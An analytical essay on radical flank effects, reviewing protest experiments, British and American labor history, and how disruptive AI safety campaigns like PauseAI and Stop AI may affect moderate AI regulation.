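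Radical protest might increase support for a moderate group while reducing support for the policy it wants. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on campaigns that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. Actions such as blocking highways and vandalizing property reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and for its central cause in five. PsyPost's *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* (2020) adds that participants regarded these actions as immoral, and that reading about extreme protests against Trump made people more willing to support him. In the French experiment, support for climate policies, such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, also fell, and it fell further as the protests became more extreme.

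Most of the recent European studies find that confrontational protest does not reduce support for a movement's demands. *How Confrontational Protest Shapes Public Opinion* (Saldivia Gonzatti, Schürmann and colleagues, 2026) reports on two surveys and two survey experiments in Germany. Peaceful demonstrations increased sympathy for the climate movement, while blockades and symbolic attacks on art reduced it. The confrontational protests did not change support for the movement's policies. Joly and colleagues also found that blocking the street did not change support for the protesters' demands.

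*Mona Lisa is not smiling anymore* (Mannoni, 2026) measured donations as well as stated views. In an experiment with about 1,000 Italians, some participants first read about climate activists who targeted works of art. Participants could then keep a cash bonus or donate it to an environmental organization. Most disapproved of the protests, but reading about them had no meaningful effect on donations, environmental attitudes or voting intentions.

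Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies by Nylund and colleagues, one of 178 psychology students in Australia and the other of 511 people in the UK. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or activists who blockaded and spray-painted property. The more extreme protests reduced support for the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that they harmed the wider climate movement or the cause of climate action.

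The most realistic experiment used real news. Vandeweerdt, in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, gives preliminary results from a British trial based on 100 articles, which the researchers drew at random from two years of mainstream coverage of disruptive environmental protests. They compared 2,573 people who had each just read one article with 649 who had read none. Readers were more likely to name the environment as a top national problem, by 13 points from a baseline of 13 percent. Support for environmental policies rose by 3 points from 47 percent, while the share who saw themselves as environmentalists fell by 5 points from 54 percent. (The researchers write these changes as percentages, but percentage points are the likelier meaning.)

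A German study also found that climate concern rose after protests, according to the Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026). The review attributes the increase to people who had not been concerned before and reports no backfire in any part of the population. The Climate Emergency Fund funds disruptive groups, so it has an interest in this result.

The table shows the main results. A dash means that the study did not test the outcome or that its published summary gives no result for it.

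| Study | View of the disruptive group or its action | Support for a milder group | Support for the cause or policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues | Worse | Higher | No change |
| Ostarek and colleagues, UK | — | Higher, cause uncertain | Higher, probably because of COP27 |
| Feinberg and colleagues | Worse | — | Lower in five of six experiments |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, France | Worse | No gain | Lower |
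| Joly and colleagues, Germany | Worse | No change | No change |
| Saldivia Gonzatti and colleagues, Germany | Worse | — | No change |
| Mannoni, Italy | Broad disapproval | — | No change |
| Vandeweerdt, UK | — | — | Higher |

Some of the disagreement in the last column may only reflect sample size. A study of 1,000 or 1,700 people can easily miss a small decline that a study of 8,001 would detect. Sample size can't explain the British trial, where support went up.

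### Why the results conflict

Much of the apparent conflict disappears when the outcomes are considered separately. *The activist's dilemma*, which people often cite against a positive flank effect, measured support for the movement using the extreme tactics and for its cause. Simpson and colleagues measured support for a different group. Willer and Feinberg worked on both papers, and the findings on support for groups are compatible. The two papers' findings on support for the cause do conflict, however, as do those of the French and British experiments.

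Literature reviews have not settled the matter. Climate Matters' *Study of the month* summarizes a systematic review by Chamberlain and Madsen (2025), which found that radical groups usually affect support for moderates, often increasing it, but are more likely to reduce it when they are violent. EHN's *Climate protests may shape politics more than you think* describes a review of 50 studies as showing that climate protests shift opinion "without triggering backlash," a claim that is too broad given the French experiment's results.

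The most promising explanation for the conflicting findings on support for moderates is what the moderates say about the radicals. *They're going too far*, a preregistered experiment on 1,407 Austrian adults, varied whether moderates criticized or endorsed another group and whether that group was radical or mild. Moderates who criticized the other group had an average support rating of 4.60 when it was radical and 3.72 when it was mild, a difference of about half a standard deviation. For moderates who endorsed the other group, the ratings were 3.96 and 3.84, too close to count as a gain. Moderates who endorsed radicals were therefore no less popular than those who endorsed other moderates, but they did not benefit from the contrast with radicals as the critics did.

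The Austrian researchers did not test moderates who kept silent, as many real organizations do. The moderates in Simpson's experiments said nothing about the radicals and still gained a little, so criticism may enlarge a flank effect without being necessary for one. When moderates take no position, participants have to decide for themselves whether the two groups belong together, which would help explain why results differ between such studies.

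It also matters whether readers have a moderate group in mind. Simpson and colleagues gave their moderate group a name, a mission and a list of activities. The articles in the British trial were mostly about Just Stop Oil, and readers identified less with the label "environmentalist" afterward. Without a moderate group for comparison, some may have extended their dislike of the activists to the label. The trial's researchers suggest a less worrying interpretation, that people who had just read about activists were saying they were not like *those* environmentalists.

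The choice of comparison may explain some of the remaining gap. A second mild group could draw support away from the moderates or make them less distinctive, so part of the gain in Simpson's experiments could come from removing that group. An experiment that included the moderates alone would test this.

None of these studies varied the time between hearing about the radical group and hearing about the moderate one, so its effect is unknown. A longer gap might favor guilt by association, which is a good reason to doubt that the results of Simpson and colleagues carry over to ordinary life, where people may hear about a blockade in March and a lobbying group in June. But timing explains less than this suggests, because the French participants also answered within a single online survey and the moderates still gained nothing.

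The studies differ on how prior sympathy affects people's reactions. Saldivia Gonzatti and colleagues found that confrontational protest reduced sympathy for the movement mainly among people on the left, because people on the right had little sympathy to lose. In the American study by Dasch and colleagues, people who sympathized with the cause gave the peaceful group about half a point more support when the other group was violent, while unsympathetic people did not react, but the difference between those two reactions was within the range of chance. Simpson and colleagues found no difference by party, and Feinberg and colleagues found that prior views mattered little. The Just Stop Oil surveys suggest some polarization. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with less support for climate policy among people who felt distant from Friends of the Earth and more support among people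 who felt close to it.

Nationality doesn't clearly explain the mixed results either. Simpson's experiments found a gain and Kane's found a null result, both with American participants. Moderates gained in Austria under one condition, but not in France or Germany. Media coverage may matter more than nationality. According to Climate Matters, Hendrik Meyer and colleagues found that German news outlets mostly linked Last Generation to extremism and crime but usually covered Fridays for Future in connection with its demands. That should help readers tell the two apart. However, right-wing populist outlets tended to treat climate protest in general as criminal, which encourages guilt by association.

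The target of a protest may matter, since blocking an oil depot inconveniences an oil company, while blocking a motorway mostly inconveniences drivers. Social Change Lab found no harm to support for climate policy after Just Stop Oil blockaded oil depots in April 2022, and a slight negative association, well within the range of chance, after the motorway blockade. The two campaigns also differed in size and publicity, so comparing them gives only weak evidence about the effect of the target. In the British trial, what the activists did and how the article reported it made few detectable differences, but only 26 people read each article, too few to reveal much about any one kind of protest.

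Public support for a protest may depend more on how people view the protesters than on the target. In a February 2024 poll that Mannoni cites, only 22 percent of Italians supported climate activists. A survey at about the same time found that 77 percent supported farmers who were blocking roads. This shows that people don't object to every blockade, though climate activists had been protesting for much longer, which may account for some of the difference.

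### How large the effects are and how long they last

The gain for moderates in both of Simpson's experiments was small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person who read about radical tactics would support the moderate group more than a randomly chosen person who read about mild tactics about 54 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no effect. The increase after the motorway blockade was 3.3 percentage points, and the summit may have caused much of it. The largest gain that looks credible is the half of a standard deviation in Austria, where the moderates had to criticize the radicals to get it.

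Small effects can still matter when millions of people see a protest, but they can also disappear by the next day. Vandeweerdt suggests that the effects of individual articles may add up, or may fade before they can. *Do protests work*, a critical review of the evidence, points out that what people tell a researcher may not match what they do. Mannoni's donation test and the questions about willingness to act only partly address this problem.

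There is little evidence on how long these effects last. The experiments generally measure opinion within minutes of participants reading the material, and Ostarek and colleagues completed their second survey within ten days of the last blockade. The longest follow-up concerns a backlash. Social Change Lab found that public attitudes toward animals had worsened after animal activists disrupted the Grand National, a famous British horse race. According to Commons Library's *Disruptive protest tactics*, the damage appeared to fade, and attitudes had improved six months later. None of these studies tracked a moderate group's gains for nearly that long.

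## Concessions made to head off radicals in labor history

Fear of radicals is a common explanation of why authorities granted workers votes and unions. The explanation rests on three premises:

1. The threat is credible, meaning that the authorities believe the radicals could do serious damage.
2. A moderate partner exists who would accept less than the radicals want.
3. A concession to that partner would reduce the threat.

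Aidt, Leon and colleagues argue in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats of revolution have systematically led rulers to extend democracy. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain why rulers would extend the vote rather than make a smaller concession. People expect rulers to withdraw a favorable policy once unrest fades, but a right to vote is harder to take back.

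There is little direct evidence of whether politicians made concessions out of fear of radicals. Their statements are weak evidence, since anyone who already wants a reform has good reason to warn of revolution. Researchers therefore look at whether support for reform was greatest where or when unrest was worst.

### Machine-breaking in England

From 1811, textile workers in the English Midlands and North who called themselves Luddites smashed machines that they blamed for low wages and shoddy work. The government sent thousands of troops. In 1812 Parliament made it a capital crime to break stocking frames, the machines used for knitting, and in January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York. The government could have worked with a moderate group, a committee of knitters led by Gravener Henson that lobbied peacefully for regulation of the trade. The House of Commons passed a weakened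 version of the committee's bill, but the House of Lords rejected it. The number of troops suggests that the government took the threat seriously, but it preferred force to a concession.

The Swing riots began in Kent in August 1830. Farm laborers burned farmhouses and haystacks, extorted money, and sent threatening letters signed by a mythical "Captain Swing". By the end of the year they had attacked 514 threshing machines. Threshing, which separates grain from chaff, had provided up to half of a laborer's winter income. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive.

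Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They searched newspaper advertisements and agricultural surveys for records of the machines in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of the parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 percent of those without one. After they adjusted for population density and other differences, each recorded machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 additional riots.

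Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the machines' effect on unrest. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type as a natural experiment. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so clay parishes had fewer machines for reasons unrelated to their laborers' mood. Soil type did not predict unrest before 1830, which supports the method. This approach produced a much larger estimate of 6.4 to 6.6 riots per machine.

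That figure is less strange than it looks, because most machines went unrecorded. Rioters attacked machines in 320 parishes, but advertisements had mentioned machines in only 36 of them. If the records missed machines at that rate everywhere, there were about 0.7 riots for each machine in use.

The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which the government commuted. No law restricted threshing machines, but the laborers may have won something directly from farmers. An early working paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that areas that had rioted slowed their adoption of new technology for decades, though the 2020 article does not repeat the claim. If that is right, the radicals gained through intimidation, without any moderate partner.

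### How the riots affected the Reform Act of 1832

Official concessions mostly benefited the middle class. The Great Reform Act did nothing for farm laborers, but it gave parliamentary seats to the growing industrial cities and extended the vote to men with enough property, which raised the electorate from 2–3 percent of the English population to 4–6 percent.

Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, asked whether the riots nevertheless helped the Act pass. The 1831 general election was in effect a referendum on reform, which the Whigs supported and the Tories opposed. Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 kilometers of each of the 244 English constituencies and compared the count with the share of seats that Whigs and their Radical allies won. That share rose from 42.9 percent in 1830 to 56.6 percent in 1831.

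Each nearby riot was associated with a gain of 0.47 percentage points for the reformers, after adjusting for earlier election results, the local economy and other differences. Riots 50 to 75 kilometers away had no clear effect, and nearby riots did not predict the result of the 1830 election, which took place before most of the riots. Both findings suggest that voters were reacting to violence they had seen, rather than that rioters happened to live in places that already favored reform.

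How much the riots mattered depends on the method:

- The basic estimate implies a gain of about 4.5 points in the average constituency, which had 9.5 riots nearby. That is a third of the total rise, although Aidt and Franck describe it as about half.
- Comparing similar constituencies with and without riots, they attribute about three-quarters of the rise to the riots.
- The riots spread along roads from the village of Sevenoaks, so Aidt and Franck also used travel time from there to predict how many riots each constituency would have. This gives 2.53 points per riot, or about 24 points on average, which is more than the entire rise.

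The last estimate is the hardest to trust, because distance from Sevenoaks is closely correlated with other features of English geography. The paper's conclusion that the reformers would have had no majority without the riots depends on which estimate is used. On the basic estimate, they would still have won about 52 percent of English seats.

Aidt and Franck interpret the reform as a response to property owners' fear of an alliance between radical leaders and the rural poor. A limited reform would satisfy the middle-class dissidents who might otherwise lead a revolution, so voters could reduce the threat without giving the rioters anything. On this reading, the Swing riots were an unusual radical flank, because the rioters had no organized political aims and their violence helped a movement they did not belong to.

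Members of Parliament seem to have reacted differently from voters. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize*, Aidt and Franck examine the vote of March 22, 1831, when the reform bill survived by 302 to 301. Violent unrest in cities made members somewhat more likely to support the bill, but rural unrest did not. Petitions and peaceful public agitation mattered more than violent unrest of either kind. Most members did not live in the places they represented, which may be why riots there frightened them less.

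The prime minister, Earl Grey, told the House of Lords that his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution", but he had favored reform long before the riots and was speaking to an audience that needed persuading. The events of May 1832 are better evidence that those in power feared unrest. Grey resigned after the Lords blocked the bill, and unrest broke out in the industrial towns, with some support from middle-class reform organizations. King William IV then gave up on forming a Tory government and promised Grey that he would create enough new lords to pass the bill if necessary. The Tories in the Lords gave way to keep their majority there.

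### The Wagner Act

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935, usually called the Wagner Act, gave most private-sector American workers an enforceable right to unionize. It banned company unions, which employers controlled, and set up the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) to enforce the law. The year before, large strikes, several led by radicals, had shut down ports, trucking and textile mills.

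In *Worker Insurgency, Radical Organization, and New Deal Labor Legislation* (1989), the political scientist Michael Goldfield argues that the strikes and the radicals forced the government to act, limited what politicians could do, and shaped the final law. Piven and Cloward, in *The Industrial Workers' Movement*, likewise argue that workers' power lies in their ability to disrupt the economy, not in their organizations. *Labor and the Political Leadership of New Deal America* describes a collection of essays, edited by Staughton Lynd, that goes further and treats the new industrial unions themselves as a means of containing more radical workers.

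In *Explaining New Deal Labor Policy* (Skocpol, Finegold and Goldfield, 1990), Theda Skocpol and Kenneth Finegold replied to Goldfield that elections and officials explain the Wagner Act better. They emphasize the liberal Democrats who entered Congress after the 1934 election and the failure of the National Industrial Recovery Act, an earlier economic program that had promised union rights but barely enforced them. Goldfield answered that protest had influenced the election, and that the Wagner Act was already certain to pass when the Supreme Court struck down the earlier law.

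The timing of the Wagner Act favors Skocpol and Finegold. Blanc points out in *Revisiting the Wagner Act & its Causes* that Wagner's first bill failed in the summer of 1934, in the middle of the strike wave, and that his second passed a year later, when fewer workers were striking. This weakens the idea that Congress simply gave way to pressure but doesn't refute it, since legislators could have been responding to the previous year's strikes. Blanc also notes that Goldfield has no evidence that protest rather than the Depression moved voters in 1934.

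The comparison with 1919 is harder to answer. A far larger share of the workforce struck that year than in any year of the 1930s. By Blanc's rough count, the main radical organizations had about 122,000 members in 1919 and 45,000 in 1934. The government responded to the apparently greater threat of 1919 with repression.

Repression was still possible in 1934, and officials facing similar strikes made different choices. At least 14 workers died in the textile strike, which failed. California's Republican governor sent in the National Guard during the San Francisco dock strike. Minnesota's governor, Floyd Olson, who needed union votes, used troops more cautiously in Minneapolis.

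Blanc considers the strikes necessary because they made labor law an urgent problem, but he thinks Wagner's persistence and a friendlier Congress were also needed. He stresses that Wagner insisted on union rights in the 1933 recovery law before the strike wave began. Moody, in *Worker insurgency and the New Deal*, replies that strikes were already increasing early that year, some of them under radical leaders. Plotke (1989), in *The Wagner Act, Again*, credits progressive liberals in alliance with a mass labor movement. This explanation fits the evidence better than either side's strongest claims.

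Congress may also have thought that it was conceding little. Many people expected the Supreme Court to overturn the Act, so a legislator could vote for it without expecting employers to have to comply with it.

The Act's design fits poorly with the aim of heading off radicals. The law explicitly protected the right to strike, and most large employers fought it and predicted that it would increase militancy. Wagner thought it would bring peace by removing the need to strike for recognition, but strikes surged in 1937, so the employers' prediction had some merit in the short run. The NLRB's early decisions helped the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), a new federation whose organizers included many Communists, more than the older and more moderate American Federation of Labor (AFL). The Communist Party had opposed the bill as a gift to big business, but it soon changed its position.

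The New Deal as a whole may have done more to weaken radical politics. Eidlin (2016), in *Why Is There No Labor Party in the United States*, compares the United States with Canada. President Franklin Roosevelt brought some labor and farm groups into the Democratic coalition and left others out, dividing a labor party's potential supporters. Canada's main parties excluded both labor and farmers, and a new left-wing party, the Cooperative Commonwealth Federation, organized them. Concessions can therefore weaken radicals in elections even if they encourage strikes.

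### Taft-Hartley and the CIO expulsions

By the late 1940s, the Communists who had helped build the CIO were a liability to it. The Taft-Hartley Act, which Congress passed over President Harry Truman's veto in 1947, required union officers to swear that they were not Communists. A union whose officers refused lost access to the NLRB. It could not ask the board for a recognition election, while rival unions could use the board to take its members. The rule also affected people who were not radicals. John L. Lewis, the anti-communist leader of the mine workers, refused on principle to sign.

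In 1949 and 1950 the CIO expelled eleven unions, with roughly a million members, for following the Communist Party's line. It then chartered a rival to the largest of them, the electrical workers' union, and competed for its members. The CIO had gained committed organizers by allying with Communists in the 1930s, but it now accepted the loss of members to end that alliance.

Communists in the unions explain only part of the Taft-Hartley Act, so it is a less clear case of a negative flank effect than it looks. The Act also banned secondary boycotts, in which a union pressures companies that do business with the employer it is fighting. It outlawed mass picketing and let states forbid contracts that required workers to join or pay a union. Employers had wanted to weaken the Wagner Act since the 1930s, and a huge strike wave in 1945 and 1946, followed by a Republican victory in the 1946 elections,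 gave them the chance. Without Communists in the unions, Congress would have had no reason for the anti-Communist oath, but it might well have passed much of the rest.

Keeping their distance from radicals did not protect moderates from the 1947 law either. The AFL had always been hostile to Communists, and according to Blanc, leaders of its craft unions had joined employers and Republicans in attacking the NLRB from 1938. The law's restrictions applied to AFL unions anyway. The CIO's expulsions came too late to prevent the law and did not win its repeal, though they probably made its 1955 merger with the AFL easier.

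The third premise fails here because Communists held office inside the unions, unlike rioters outside a movement, who may lose support when moderates get a deal. A concession that strengthened the unions would also have strengthened the Communists, so legislators who feared Communist influence had a reason to give the moderates less.

### Which premises held

| Case | Credible threat | Moderate partner | Would a concession reduce the threat? | What the authorities did |
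|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites, 1811–1816 | Yes, but the army could contain it | Yes, the knitters' committee | Possibly, but Parliament did not try it | Repressed the Luddites and rejected regulation |
| Swing riots and the Reform Act, 1830–1832 | Yes for nearby voters, less clearly for members of Parliament | Yes, Whigs and middle-class reformers | Yes, by keeping the middle class from allying with the poor | Repressed the laborers and gave the middle class votes |
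| Wagner Act, 1935 | Yes as disruption, doubtful as revolution | Yes, the established unions | Disputed, and strikes rose at first | Granted union rights that radicals shared |
| Taft-Hartley Act, 1947 | Yes, as Communist influence within unions | Yes, the AFL and most CIO leaders | No, because it would strengthen the radicals too | Restricted all unions |

Every case had a credible threat and a moderate partner, so these cannot explain why authorities conceded in some cases and not in others. The third premise explains more, but not why the government chose repression in 1919 and union rights in 1935. In both successful cases, a powerful sponsor already wanted the reform for other reasons. Grey led the government in 1831, and Wagner had an unusually sympathetic Congress in 1935. The Luddites' moderate allies had no comparable sponsor. Unrest seems to have helped such sponsors win over people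 who would otherwise have resisted, which is a smaller role than frightening a hostile government into reform.

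## Radical demands and disruptive protest in the AI campaigns

Protests against AI have caused nothing like the disorder of 1830 or the strikes of 1934, so radicals in this movement are unlikely to help its moderates by creating a crisis. To help, they would have to make milder rules look reasonable or get politicians and companies to discuss proposals they had been ignoring.

### Who is radical compared with whom

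The AI groups differ in both demands and tactics, and those with the most extreme demands are often law-abiding. PauseAI wants a pause enforced by an international treaty. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a treaty banning superintelligence. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. Both demands are radical compared with the audits and safety standards that most policy organizations ask for.

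Stop AI split from PauseAI over tactics. According to PauseAI, as quoted in Transformer, its leaders would not let Kirchner and Reichstadter take illegal direct action, so the two founded their own group. Stop AI has since treated much of the AI safety field as an opponent. In February 2025, one of its protesters got on stage at a conference of effective altruists, whose movement funds much of the field, and insulted a speaker who chairs a trust that helps govern Anthropic. The group has also criticized Yudkowsky, even though he is widely seen as radical.

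PauseAI does not see itself as a radical group. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, and Matilda da Rui borrow four roles from the activist Bill Moyer: citizens, reformers who work inside institutions, change agents who organize the public, and rebels who force an issue onto the agenda from outside. They call PauseAI a change agent and reserve "rebel" for groups that build on general anti-AI feeling. But flank effects depend on how outsiders see a group, and da Rui and Fournes admit that most readers probably consider PauseAI a rebel group because it holds protests.

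### Blockades, hunger strikes and marches

Police arrested three protesters, including Reichstadter, at OpenAI's doors in February 2025. The case later brought Stop AI more publicity when someone from the public defender's office climbed on stage at an event to serve OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a subpoena. In September 2025, Reichstadter and two others went on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices.

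One of them, Michael Trazzi, spent a week outside Google DeepMind in London. He told Transformer, in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that a one-day protest was no way to pressure a company and that he wanted to be "actually being annoying". He asked DeepMind to promise to stop developing frontier models if every other major lab did the same. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis later expressed support for a pause on roughly those terms, but there is no evidence that the hunger strike persuaded him.

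Trazzi later helped organize marches under the name Stop the AI Race, which makes the same conditional demand of every lab's chief executive. This demand is milder than a ban because no company has to stop alone, and it can attract people who dislike anti-AI protest in general. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) praises the demand's elegance and says he would not have joined a march whose message was simply that AI is bad.

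Turnout in 2026 grew, but unevenly:

- In spring, about 150 people marched in San Francisco, by the loose count of a speaker who wrote *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*. Nearly all of them came because they knew someone else who was going.
- A PauseAI protest in London drew 300, which da Rui and Fournes called the largest AI safety protest up to that time.
- On July 11, hundreds marched in San Francisco from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Hunter (2026), in *Photos*.
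- On September 17, about two dozen rallied outside a technology conference in the same city, as Torrez (2026) reported in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*.
- On October 20, activists in 50 American cities and campuses walked out to demand a freeze on AI. About two dozen came to OpenAI's office, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026).
- On November 21, a PauseAI rally drew about 1,000 people, and on December 5 hundreds marched to Downing Street with the climate group Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug UK. Both figures come from Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*.

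Yudkowsky and Soares will schedule a march in Washington only if 100,000 people pledge to come, because small marches "can send the wrong message" (*March to Stop Superintelligence*, on their book's website). By the end of May 2026, 1,056 people had pledged.

Nobody appears to have surveyed the public before and after any of these events, as Social Change Lab did for Just Stop Oil, so their effect on opinion is unknown. PauseAI's clearest influence on politicians came through a letter to Hassabis, which its British chapter got 60 policymakers to sign.

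### The argument that demanding a ban helps milder rules

Some campaigners expect the demand for a ban to make licensing or mandatory testing look reasonable. The argument has four premises:

1. Voters or legislators hear the demand for a ban and take it seriously enough to compare other proposals with it.
2. They see the groups that want testing as separate from the groups that want a ban.
3. The comparison makes testing more attractive to them.
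4. Their better opinion of testing changes what governments or companies do.

The first premise was doubtful when the demand came from a few dozen sidewalk protesters. It became more plausible in September 2026, when Senator Sanders was pushing to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI.

Opponents have good reason to attack the second premise, that the public can tell radicals from moderates. Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers" for a firebomb attack on Altman's home (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That label covers anyone who warns of extinction, whatever they want done about it. The policy analyst Anton Leicht doubts that the public will tell the groups apart. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, he accepts that radicals can help moderates who are clearly distinct from them. But he thinks AI safety organizations will not be distinct enough, because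 few people know the field and the same funders may support both kinds of group.

The third premise has the most direct evidence against it. In the experiments by Simpson and colleagues, radical demands did not raise support for a moderate group and badly hurt the group that made them. But participants read about an invented organization only once, and hearing senators and well-known scientists repeat a demand for years could affect people differently.

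Even if the contrast works, there may be few people left to persuade, since a large majority in the Quinnipiac poll supported independent safety standards. The moderates lack votes in Congress. A demand for a ban might still help win them by letting a legislator present testing as the compromise, or by making companies prefer testing to something worse. The experiments on public opinion did not test either possibility.

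### McKibben's divestment campaign

Climate politics supplies better evidence that a radical demand can help. In 2012 Bill McKibben, a writer and co-founder of 350.org, began urging universities and other institutions to sell their investments in fossil fuel companies. He treated the industry as an enemy to defeat, which was radical at the time. But the campaign relied mainly on lawful pressure, so it is a closer parallel to PauseAI than a road blockade would be.

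Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman (2019), in *Bill McKibben's Influence on U.S. Climate Change Discourse*, used software to map how topics were connected in about 42,000 news articles from 2011 to 2015. The divestment campaign made limited progress on divestment, but ideas once marginal in the American debate, such as a carbon tax, gained attention and legitimacy. Business publications also took up the campaign's theme in calmer language, writing about "stranded assets", meaning oil and coal reserves that could lose their value if governments limited emissions.

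This is consistent with the experiments, which measured support for a moderate group. Schifeling and Hoffman studied which ideas the press treated as worth discussing. They call what they found a radical flank effect, but it is closer to a shift in the Overton window. A demand for a ban on superintelligence could put testing rules in the news without increasing support for the organizations that propose them.

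Schifeling and Hoffman had no comparable debate without a figure like McKibben to use as a comparison, and other events could have produced the same pattern. President Barack Obama announced a climate plan in 2013, and governments were negotiating toward the Paris Agreement of 2015. The financial think tank Carbon Tracker had published its analysis of "unburnable carbon" in 2011, and McKibben took some of his best-known figures from it. The study supports a claim about attention but provides little evidence about effects on law, since Congress did not pass a carbon tax.

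McKibben's campaign also had the advantage that local activists could win by getting a single university to divest. PauseAI needs governments or all the leading labs to act together, so its supporters may wait years for any visible success.

### California's two AI safety bills

SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest and most expensive AI models to write safety plans, undergo yearly outside audits, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The state could have sued developers that failed to do so. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings.

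In September 2025 Newsom signed a lighter bill by Wiener, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. It has no audit or shutdown requirement and no special liability for catastrophes. Anthropic endorsed it.

The demand for a ban does not seem to have been enough to make SB 1047 look moderate. An open letter in March 2023, with thousands of signatures, had called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems, and PauseAI had been protesting since that year. Some opponents of the bill still dismissed it as a response to science fiction, which looks more like guilt by association with the radical demands than a benefit from contrast with them.

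The timing of events in 2025 also gives the theory little support. The legislature gave SB 53 its final approval on September 13, three days before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out and while the hunger strikes were still new. The book and the strikes could have influenced Newsom's decision to sign the bill, but not its contents.

The second bill's success has simpler explanations. After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts, who recommended transparency rules in June 2025, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 along those lines. The new bill also required much less of the companies. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, which left California free to act.

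The fight over SB 1047 may well have made SB 53 look mild to Newsom, but that would not count as a radical flank effect. The same senator wrote both bills, with some of the same organizations behind him. Asking for a lot and then settling for less is a bargaining tactic that one group can use without radicals.

Some supporters of a pause drew a different lesson from the veto of SB 1047. They argue that if companies will fight even a bill that limited, moderates gain nothing by asking for less. SB 53 is evidence against the strong form of this claim, since asking for less did produce a law, though the law lacked the audits that moderates had wanted.

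### Coxon's resignation and the company statements of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. Coxon had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities. Coxon's post had 104 million views by the next day (Hopkins, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed about the danger. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, and campaigners soon took that estimate to Downing Street (IBTimes UK, *'10% Chance of Extinction'*, 2026).

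Protesters had been making equally alarming claims for three years. Coxon and Hubinger were harder to dismiss because they had built or studied the systems themselves, and Coxon had given up a job to speak. Resignations like Coxon's can make a radical claim respectable without any disruption. But they do not necessarily help moderates, because someone who believes Coxon may conclude that testing rules are too weak.

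Four days later, on September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that companies needed to pace the development of advanced AI. Elon Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. The firmest promise was a more modest one, to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with desks, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Such access is close to what moderates have asked for, but falls far short of a pause.

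Companies appear to be accepting inspectors to avoid a ban, which would be a positive radical flank effect. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others, and gives Sanders's proposal as the extreme alternative. On this reading, the radical pressure that mattered came from a senator's bill rather than from protesters blocking entrances.

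Several other causes fit the same sequence of events:

- Coxon's resignation came between Sanders's proposal and the statements, and ABC News links the companies' change of position to it.
- The midterm elections were 51 days away, and legislators had noticed that voters were worried about AI and disliked data centers.
- The executives may have believed what they wrote. Amodei warned that rogue AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months.
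- The leading companies may have wanted rules that would protect them from competitors. David Sacks called this possibility "regulatory capture" and dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government.

Sanders's ban also had little chance of passing in a Republican Congress. Executives might still have feared what a later Congress would do, but that would have given them less reason to concede than an imminent threat.

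Street protest is even harder to credit with the companies' change of position. The July march asked the same executives for a public commitment and passed their employees' offices, so it could have had some influence inside the companies. But only about two dozen people came to the San Francisco rally five days after the statements, and PauseAI's largest rally was in November. Coxon's resignation probably helped the marches more than the marches influenced the companies.

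### The dispute over a mass movement

PauseAI argues that politicians need a reason to act on what they already believe. Da Rui and Fournes say that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support. An organized group of voters would make it safer for politicians like her to take a position. Da Rui and Fournes also think the organization has to exist before a crisis, because the opportunity a crisis creates may be brief. Since 2023, PauseAI has built groups in more than 15 countries on less than $600,000.

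The pause campaigners chose their demand partly because it is simple. They believe a movement cannot rally behind a carefully hedged list of policies. They describe the pause as a means of preventing catastrophe and say they would support a better means if one appeared.

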